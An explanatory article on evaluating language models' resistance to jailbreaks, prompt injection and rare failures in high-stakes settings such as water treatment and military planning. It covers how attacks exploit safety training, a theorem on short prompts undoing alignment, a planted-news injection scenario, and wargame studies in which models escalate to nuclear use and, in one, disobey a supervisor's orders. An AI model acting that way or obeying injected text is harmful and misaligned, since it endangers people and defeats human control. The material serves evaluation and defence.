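# Testing how well aligned language models resist jailbreaks and adversarial inputs in high-stakes use

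## What jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and black swans are

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it to follow instructions and refuse requests for harmful help. An aligned model is a language model trained to follow its developer's intended rules, including the rule to refuse such requests. This training usually works, but it fails when somebody finds an input that gets around it, and it can fail in situations that nobody prepared for. These failures matter most in high-stakes use, where a few bad decisions can cause serious, irreversible harm. Evaluators look for them by red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail.

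### From a trained model to a deployed system

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) points out that this collection contains enough falsehood, abuse and bias for the same behaviour to appear in the model. In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers show the model many instructions paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it.

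In preference training, people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind they prefer more likely. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns those comparisons into a numerical reward and trains the model to score well on it. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists the main current variants: reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, direct preference optimization (which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model), and fine-tuning on the best of several sampled answers. Refusal training uses the same methods on harmful requests, with a refusal as the preferred answer.

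All of this changes how likely the model is to produce a given text, but it doesn't install a rule that the program cannot break. A refusal is a likely output in the same sense that "Paris" is after a question about the capital of France, and a different context can make the refusal unlikely.

Users seldom interact with the model by itself. The operator adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and chooses settings such as how random the model's answers are. Developers can also add defences. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts the places they can do so into five: a filter on the input, the system prompt, further training of the model, intervention while the model generates its answer, and a filter on the output. Many of the filters are classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or responses and block those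 they classify as harmful. The term "safeguards" covers everything meant to stop harmful use, from refusal training to monitoring and account controls.

Two Anthropic products show how much these additions matter. According to Quartz (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying architecture and differ mainly in their output controls, some of which are removed for the vetted organisations that use Mythos 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that when Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answered instead. A tester who sent Fable 5 such a request was therefore also testing a classifier and a second model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after the launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Settling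 such a dispute requires first defining what was under attack and what would count as a failure.

### Who causes the failure

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) groups two hazards under robustness: black swans, which are unpredictable accidents, and adversaries, who craft threats on purpose. Adversaries have since gained two ways to attack language models, through the user's own prompt and through material written by someone other than the user.

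| Term | Meaning | Who causes the failure | A harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent | The user | A library's assistant has a rule against giving away the endings of novels. A reader words a question so that it does |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or email, which it then follows | A third party | A book review contains a hidden line addressed to AI assistants. The library's assistant, asked for a summary, recommends the reviewer's own novel |
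| Adversarial input | Any input chosen by someone to make the model fail | The user or a third party | A prankster spells a title so that the assistant files a cookbook under astronomy |
| Black swan | A rare, unforeseen situation with large consequences, which need not involve an attacker | Nobody | A self-driving car meets a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down, which it ought to disregard |

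Adversarial input is the broadest of the attack terms and covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Older research mostly concerned inputs that cause mistakes, such as a wrong label on a picture. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) observe in *Jailbroken* that a jailbreak instead aims to make the model use an ability it has been trained to withhold. The result can be a correct answer that the model should not have given.

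Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak formally. The attacker takes a harmful request that the aligned model would normally refuse, transforms it into a new prompt, and succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The response must be judged against the original because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and finding one is much more serious than finding a jailbreak that works on a single request.

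The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection. Refusal training offers little help because the hidden instruction may seem innocent (recommend this book, forward this message) and be wrong only because it came from someone with no right to give it.

The term "black swan" comes from the writer Nassim Taleb, and *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) defines it as a rare and high-risk event. Nobody designs a black swan, unlike an attack. People usually explain black swans by changes in the world after training, but the paper argues that they can also arise in an unchanging world, when people or systems misjudge how likely an event is or how much harm it would do. For an evaluator, an input's rarity helps in estimating the danger from accidents but is almost no help in estimating the danger from attackers. An attacker can search for an input that turns up by chance once in ten million uses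 and, having found it, send it every day. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested, as a possibility for research, that building systems to withstand an adversary's worst case might also protect them against accidental ones.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

The standard explanation goes back to Wei and colleagues in 2023, who proposed two causes.

They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very improbable continuation. Sometimes safety does not outweigh the other two goals, and the model complies. In one check on GPT-4, the researchers reversed the accompanying instructions of such an attack but kept the harmful requests, and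 the model produced no forbidden behaviour on any request in the set.

The second cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities, such as reading an unusual encoding, that safety training never covered. When a harmful request comes in such a form, the model can process it but has not been trained to refuse it, so it answers.

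Wei and colleagues tested this idea by designing new attacks around the two causes and trying them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 requests from the developers' own red teaming and 317 others that they did not look at until they had collected the data. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 that earlier safety work was meant to fix. From this they argued that larger models would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what the training optimises, which does not change with size, and a more capable model has more abilities that safety training can miss. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they guard.

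Those models are long out of date, and the percentages don't describe current ones. The explanation has remained more useful, although the paper called it a hypothesis. Successful attacks based on an explanation show that it helps in finding attacks, but not that it identifies the true cause. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood and the two causes as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims new experimental support for mismatched generalization.

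### What Wolf and colleagues proved

Wolf and colleagues proved a theorem about whether better training could close the gaps altogether. The theorem applies to a simplified picture of a language model, and its conclusion depends heavily on the simplifications.

Give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. The model's alignment on that behaviour is the average score of the sentences it produces. Now write the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of two components:

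P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is ill-behaved and P₊ well-behaved, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed a prompt. Alignment training makes α small. The theorem then assumes that:

- α is greater than zero, so training has made the bad behaviour rare without removing it;
- P₋ stays bad whatever the prompt, with an average score never above some negative number γ;
- the two components stay distinguishable, in that on text drawn from P₋ their predictions for the next sentence differ on average by more than a fixed amount β, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions (the KL divergence);
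- the model's weights are frozen, so that only the prompt can change its behaviour.

Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0, however small, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The length it needs, in sentences, is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The argument treats a prompt as Bayesian evidence about which component is writing. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are α/(1 − α) multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s), and each further sentence typical of P₋ multiplies those odds by about e^β. This exponential growth quickly makes up for even a very small α. With α at one in a billion, β at 10 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of about 2.4 sentences. If α is a thousand times smaller, it gives about 3.1. These values of α and β are plausible, since Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 and log 1/α at 18 to 30 for Llama-family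 models on two behaviours.

Further theorems, some with extra assumptions, cover several obvious remedies. A protective system prompt makes the attacker write extra text in proportion to the prompt's length. Conversation also increases the text needed, because the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊. Sampling n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β sentences to what the attacker must write. With β at 10, choosing the best of a thousand answers adds about 0.7 of a sentence.

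Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, but the proof also assumes that the two parts can be distinguished, which can be false. It also builds its prompt from P₋, which a real attacker can't access directly. Wolf and colleagues used a separately trained, badly behaved model as a stand-in for P₋, and Llama 2 13B chat lost its alignment within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. They found that β was about five times larger in the RLHF-trained model than in the pretrained one, and conjectured that alignment training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish. The result covers only the next sentence, not a long, usable harmful answer, and it doesn't account for a separate classifier that reads the output and blocks it. It shows that making a behaviour less likely in a frozen model doesn't remove it, but it doesn't estimate how hard a particular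 deployed system is to break.

Developers have not claimed to have solved jailbreaks in practice. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it suspects that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider".

### Attack success rate

If some attacks will always succeed, evaluators need to count them. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of either attack attempts or harmful requests attacked that make the model fail. Having two definitions causes a lot of confusion. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name suggests a share of attacks, but published figures usually give the share of goals that the attacker reached, counted by rules that vary from study to study.

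Suppose an evaluator takes ten harmful requests and attacks each one twenty times. A judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure, marks 12 failures in the 200 attempts. They fall on four of the requests, and only one request failed at the first attempt. The same log now supports three rates:

- per attempt, 12 out of 200, or 6%;
- per request, counting the first attempt only, 1 out of 10, or 10%;
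- per request, counting any failure in twenty attempts, 4 out of 10, or 40%.

The last of these increases just by repeating the request. If a request has probability p of producing a failure on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one failure in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which p is 1% and K is 392, so the chance is 98%.

A reader needs the full log to convert between the per-attempt failure rate and the per-request rate, which is the share of requests that fail at least once. For example, if ten requests each fail 10% of the time, the per-attempt rate is 10%. It is also 10% if one of the ten always fails and the other nine never do. After twenty attempts on each request, the expected per-request rate is 88% in the first case and 10% in the second.

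Repeating a request without any jailbreak can make a model fail almost as often as a strong jailbreak does. Earlier researchers sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, once each and with no jailbreak, and reported failures on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each, with the randomness of the answers turned up, and 83% of the requests produced at least one failure. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88% on that model, under a somewhat different judge. Some of the 160 requests were so mild that answering them broke no sensible rule, so the absolute rates are unreliable, but this does not explain the rise from 31% to 83%, because both tests used the same requests. An attacker who can retry freely and needs only one answer has a chance of success much closer to 83% than to 31%.

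## How rare failures must be when one is too many

An evaluator can't judge whether a model is safe enough to deploy from its failure rate alone, because the tolerable rate depends on how much harm a single failure does and whether anybody can repair it. An assistant that drafts letters for a water company can get one letter in a hundred wrong and still be useful. The same rate would be intolerable in a model that sets the dose of disinfectant in a town's drinking water.

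### When retraining is enough

Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". All that matters then is the model's average behaviour over a period much longer than its developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. The developer can train the model on the decisions that come up, without having to foresee the difficult cases. When the inputs change, the model does badly for a while and then adapts, which does little harm overall because each mistake does little harm.

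In Christiano's formal version, the goal is to lose at most on the order of ρk√T compared with an aligned model. Here ρ is the largest difference that the choice of a single output can make, k is the delay, in decisions, before the developer can train on what happened, and T is the total number of decisions. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks over time. It is ρk/100 after 10,000 decisions and ρk/1,000 after a million. Known results on continuous learning give such a bound for convex loss functions, a mathematically simple class. Neural networks fall outside that class, so Christiano offers a heuristic argument for them. He also assumes that the training objective measures harm correctly.

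The bound is useful only while ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. For the letters, ρ is small because an apology is enough to make up for a mistake. For the disinfectant, ρ includes people being poisoned, so a loss of several times ρ would be a disaster even if it stayed within the bound. Retraining afterwards would only make further poisonings less likely.

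People can still do some learning before they make an irreversible decision. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* points out that people can learn from smaller failures, and that they sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by working first in similar enough settings with lower stakes. Testing a model before deployment is this kind of preparation. It is least reliable against black swans, which nobody thought to test for, and against attackers, who can choose their inputs after the tests are over.

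### From the stakes to a rate

Suppose a model makes n decisions, and each has the same independent probability p of an irreversible failure. As with repeated attacks on a single request, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each decision, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 decisions is about 63%. The average number of failures is one, but some runs of 10,000 contain none and others contain several.

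An evaluator can use the formula in reverse by first fixing q, the tolerable chance of any failure over the whole deployment. The failure rate p must then be no higher than 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n), which is very nearly q/n for small q. If a thousand waterworks each consult the model 27 times a day, together they consult it about 10 million times a year. If the operators accept a 1% chance of an irreversible failure in a year, p can be at most about 1 in a billion.

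| Failure rate per decision | Chance of a failure in 10,000 decisions | In 1 million | In 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | practically certain | practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

Ordinary benchmark scores are far from this range. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) write that people might consider a benchmark solved at 99% accuracy, but a system with a 1% error rate per step should fail after about 100 steps of a longer task.

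Other industries have had to choose a value for q, and they tie it to how severe the failure would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives two examples. In aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

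Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* retraces the calculation behind the aviation figure. In the 1970s there were roughly four accidents per million hours of operation. Attributing a tenth of them to aircraft systems gives four per 10 million hours, and regulators aimed for less than one. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause such an accident, and divided by 100 to get a limit of one per billion hours for each condition.

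An evaluator can copy aviation's method but not its failure limit, which is set per flight-hour. Converting it to a limit per decision requires knowing how many decisions the model makes in an hour. A model that made one decision a second would need a failure rate of 1 in 3.6 trillion per decision to meet the aviation standard.

Language models seldom have an agreed q. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of the most advanced models mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. These thresholds stand in for risk but don't specify how likely or severe a harm may be. The evaluator therefore has to get q from the operator or a regulator. Showing through testing that a model meets a rate near 1 in a billion is a further problem.

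Since p counts only irreversible failures, the model can err more often if something catches its errors. If an alarm stops 99 of every 100 wrong doses before the water leaves the plant, the model can choose a wrong dose once in 10 million decisions and still meet the target. This assumes that the model's errors get past the alarm no more often than chance would predict.

### Where the formula misleads

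All thousand waterworks run the same model, so an input that misleads it at one plant is likely to mislead it at the others. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone and no unexpected shock occurs.

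Correlation between failures also changes the calculation. Suppose a supplier changes the format of a sensor reading one night, giving each of 1,000 plants a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous dose. If the plants fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 63%, and the chance that all of them fail is negligible. If they can only fail together, the chance of any failure falls to 0.1%, but a failure then leaves a thousand towns with bad water on the same morning. A country that could send clean water to one town may be unable to supply them all. The average number of failures is one in both cases, but when failures are correlated, the formula overstates the chance that something goes wrong and badly understates how much can go wrong at once.

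Buying models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

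*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that any claim of excessive agreement between models depends on the baseline the analyst picks. For example, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so a baseline that assumes models choose among them at random may set the expected agreement too low. The choice of baseline matters less to an evaluator than to a theorist, because if a thousand towns' water plants fail together, the towns are just as short of water whether the cause was a shared design or a misleading question.

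A second difficulty is that the formula counts every failure equally, however much damage it does. Losses are often heavy-tailed, with a few very large ones making up much of the total. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 dosing errors cost £1,000 each in wasted water and the remaining one costs £1 billion. The average error then costs about £1 million. But an evaluator who examines 100 errors has a 90% chance of seeing only £1,000 errors, and so of estimating the average at £1,000.

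Aviation regulators set a separate limit for each class of severity. Under *AC 25.1309-1*, a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, a major failure condition must have an average probability below 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour, and a catastrophic one below 1 in a billion. A single rate for all errors mostly measures the minor ones, so an evaluator of language models can likewise report a separate rate for each class.

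The p in the formula is an average-case rate, the share of ordinary inputs on which the model fails. An attacker who searches for rare inputs makes the worst-case rate matter instead, which is the failure rate on the input the model handles worst. A model that always fails on one input in a billion and handles all the others perfectly meets the target on average, but its worst-case rate is 100%. The risk from an attacker depends mainly on how hard the failing inputs are to find. Even for accidents, the average-case rate is a guide only if the test inputs resemble those in use.

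### What determines a failure's reach

Two models with the same failure rate can do very different amounts of damage. Christiano's ρ and k help explain why, because an operator can reduce both without changing the model.

Speed matters mainly because it increases k. If the plant's laboratory tests the water every four hours, a model that adjusts the dose once an hour makes four bad adjustments before anyone knows, while one that adjusts it every second makes 14,400. Markets and battlefields are harder because opponents there react at the same speed.

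Reversibility matters because it changes ρ. Operators can drain water from a holding tank, but they can't recall it once it reaches people's kitchens. A tank that holds six hours' supply therefore makes many otherwise irreversible errors expensive but reversible, as long as the laboratory's results arrive within those six hours.

Human review can also reduce ρ if the reviewer has enough time. Reviewing 27 decisions a day at five minutes each takes two and a quarter hours, which is feasible for a plant. At one decision a second, the reviewer can only approve whatever appears. The operator could instead send only large changes for review, but Christiano describes how a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. The operator would therefore need to limit the running total of changes as well as the size of each unreviewed change. The reviewer also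 needs information that doesn't come from the model, such as a separate chlorine reading, or the check will mostly test how convincing the model's explanation is.

### Redundancy and shared weaknesses

Engineers can object that a language model shouldn't have to reach a failure rate of 1 in a billion by itself, because they routinely build safe systems out of faulty parts, and the safety comes from how the parts are arranged. For example, the rule on aircraft wiring in the US Code of Federal Regulations, *System safety*, requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and that it not result from any single failure.

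Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the benefit of layering protections depends on how independently the layers fail. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in 10 billion cases if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Even a little correlation can greatly raise the combined failure rate. If 1 input in 1,000 defeats all ten layers, that rate cannot fall below 1 in 1,000, however good the layers are otherwise. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail, and concluded that the cheap techniques, including RLHF, share almost all of their failure conditions. They call the analysis exploratory, and it is based on argument rather than experiment.

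Redundancy can nevertheless work extremely well. Meyerson and colleagues had a small model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for each move separately and sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability r and competes with one wrong alternative, the vote picks the wrong move with probability

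1 / (1 + (r/(1 − r))³).

For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly what they observed on short answers, this is about 1 in a billion. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

The errors in that experiment were mostly random. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. The researchers also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which reduced the number of moves the model repeatedly got wrong. The puzzle never changed, the prompt contained the strategy, and nobody was trying to make the model fail. But an attacker looks for an input on which the model is usually wrong, and voting then makes a wrong answer even more likely. If r drops to 10%, the same formula puts the chance of a wrong answer at 99.9%.

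Software engineers encountered shared errors long before language models existed. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write the same missile-defence program, then ran a million tests. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed, but on some tests as many as eight failed together. People working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

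Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, but independent failures at the same rates would have left fewer than one. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar shortfall across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

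These results concern programs and puzzles, not jailbreaks, but they suggest how much protection an evaluator should expect from each kind of backup. Sampling the same model again removes random errors but not its systematic weaknesses. Using a second language model removes some of those too. But Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks an error as correct whenever it would have made the same one.

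The most independent protection is usually something that doesn't process language, such as a valve that cannot open beyond a safe dose. No prompt can affect it, but it guards only against the harms its designer foresaw. Comparing two systems is also more useful when disagreement triggers a safe state instead of a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. Not every system can stay stopped as long as a train can. A town's water supply, for example, can stop only until its tanks run out.

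## What a brief failure can do in military use

The same language model can draft a general's travel memo and summarise the reports that lead to an air strike. It may fail equally often at both, but nobody can undo the strike. An evaluator therefore has to know what armed forces use these models for and how many steps separate each use from an irreversible act.

### What armed forces use the models for

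The best-documented deployment is GenAI.mil, a portal that the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, opened in December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial language models. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that over 1.7 million of the department's more than 3 million personnel used it in the first nine months. The portal began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on 31 August 2026. Both additions may handle sensitive but unclassified information. The department intends ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials have also used the portal to write reports to Congress, according to Hale's *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026).

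Most of this is office work, but the portal is growing. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that by July the portal supported more than 100,000 custom agents, which are models set up for particular tasks. Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said it was considering taking the portal to higher classification levels.

The Pentagon can announce an AI model months before putting it into use. In February 2026, MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* covered the department's partnership with OpenAI and described Grok as already on the platform. But *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both arrived at the end of August, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing.

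One supplier, Anthropic, has confirmed uses nearer to combat. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks for which US national security agencies used Claude. Amodei, the company's chief executive, also said it was the first developer of frontier models to put them on the government's classified networks. His list doesn't include target development, the work of finding and vetting things to strike, although operational planning could cover some of it.

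The evidence for other uses comes from press reports. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a Bloomberg story that the department tested five language models on military planning in 2023. It also describes Project Maven, which can pick out potential targets in drone footage, but Maven's image analysis doesn't show that a language model chooses targets. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) cites reports that the US Army and Marine Corps had adopted language models to help with battle planning, and that Britain, Australia and China were exploring military uses. On this evidence, an evaluator can treat intelligence, planning and cyber operations as confirmed uses and target development as a possible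 one.

### From a false report to a strike

Suppose an army headquarters has one night to decide whether a warehouse at the edge of a town holds enemy ammunition. A model condenses 400 reports, including patrol notes, intercepted messages, local news and social media posts, into a single page.

The failure begins when an opponent publishes a false story about the warehouse on a local news site and two social media accounts repeat it. The story may be a plain lie, which could fool a human reader too, or it may carry a prompt injection aimed at the model. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports complaints from service members that the GenAI.mil portal draws on stored Google search results by default, which could corrupt its answers.

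The model then writes that three sources confirm the ammunition, although all three go back to one web page. Refusal training doesn't help here, because the officer has only asked for a summary.

That officer has ten minutes to check the page. Reading all 400 reports at three minutes each would take 20 hours, so she reads three. If she picks them at random, she has about a 2% chance of opening any of the planted items. If the page linked each claim to its sources, she would have a much better chance of catching the error in the same ten minutes, because she could open the three reports that matter and might notice that two of them copy the first.

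If a language model briefly fails and misreports what a warehouse is being used for, an officer could approve a strike on a building where families are sheltering. The same mistake in a supply plan would send a lorry on a wasted journey.

Rivera and colleagues warn that people who face too much information may carry out a model's proposals with little deliberation, effectively leaving the decisions to the model. Something similar happened long before language models with Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's operators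 had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and included little on identifying false alarms, and the battery had poor links to other units that might have known what the object was. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The crews faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later counted nine missile attacks and 41,000 coalition flights. At those numbers, a system that recognised every missile and misread only one flight in 10,000 would raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones. A rare classification error was enough to cause the failure, without any attack on the system, because the crew had no time and no second source to check it against.

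### How models behave in simulated crises

Real crises are too rare to provide test data, so researchers have put language models into wargames, which are simulated conflicts with set roles and rules. The studies described here test the models' judgement without jailbreaks or adversarial inputs. Those from 2024 used models that developers have since replaced, so their figures are out of date, but later researchers have built on their designs.

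Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 days. Each day every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral one, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack. They scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

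All five models escalated at first. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Only 0.21% of its actions were nuclear, but the nations took so many actions that this came to 1.2 nuclear actions per simulated fortnight. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions in any scenario. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They gave some nations conflicting goals and expected the wording of their prompts to affect the results.

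A human comparison makes it easier to judge how much escalation is too much. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides one from 214 national security experts, who played a two-move game in 48 teams about a US–China crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated such teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number of such actions was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

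A model with a high count of matches can still be unsafe. GPT-3.5 had the most, but it was also more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. It fired even more often when the researchers added the president's instructions to the briefing, one of which was to avoid escalation. The models also failed to represent different kinds of people. Their decisions didn't change significantly when the prompt described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, and the team discussions they wrote contained hardly any real disagreement.

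Both studies made the models choose from a list, but Shrivastava and colleagues asked five models for written advice in a version of the same Taiwan crisis. They collected 20 answers at a time and compared every pair, using a score that runs from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To interpret the score, they first tested it on texts they had deliberately altered. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, reordering sentences gave 0.17 and changing the meaning gave 0.37, so they treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of different advice. All five models gave inconsistent advice by this measure, GPT-4 most of all. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the usual randomness did.

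Inconsistent advice is not necessarily bad, because Lamparth and colleagues designed the crisis to have no best response, and two competent advisers might well disagree about it. But an officer who asks the model once sees only one of its possible answers and has no sign that another run would have recommended something else.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory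 one to represent an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Each model appeared 14 times, because it played 12 games against its rivals and both sides of one game against itself. The table gives the share of appearances in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
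|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three events. The 7% is one deliberate choice by Gemini. The 14% is two games in which GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. The more striking result is that no model in any game chose one of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

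In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances and won 75% of the time. An evaluator who had tested it only without deadlines would have called it restrained. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent. He also warns that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two.

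These percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government. Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial and notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The game also had winners and losers, and in some prompts the model read that its opportunity might not come again. An aggressive move here may show that the model is playing to win, and it does not break any of the developer's rules.

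#### Other tests on newer models

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar behaviour in other recent models, citing a 2025 study by Xu and others. The study covered 12 models, including o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. Some of the models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

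*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland's sovereignty. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. Mistral Large 3 took an escalatory action in 5.3% of rounds without the priming and 20.6% with it. The study counted economic pressure and hostile rhetoric as escalation, so its rates aren't comparable with Payne's.

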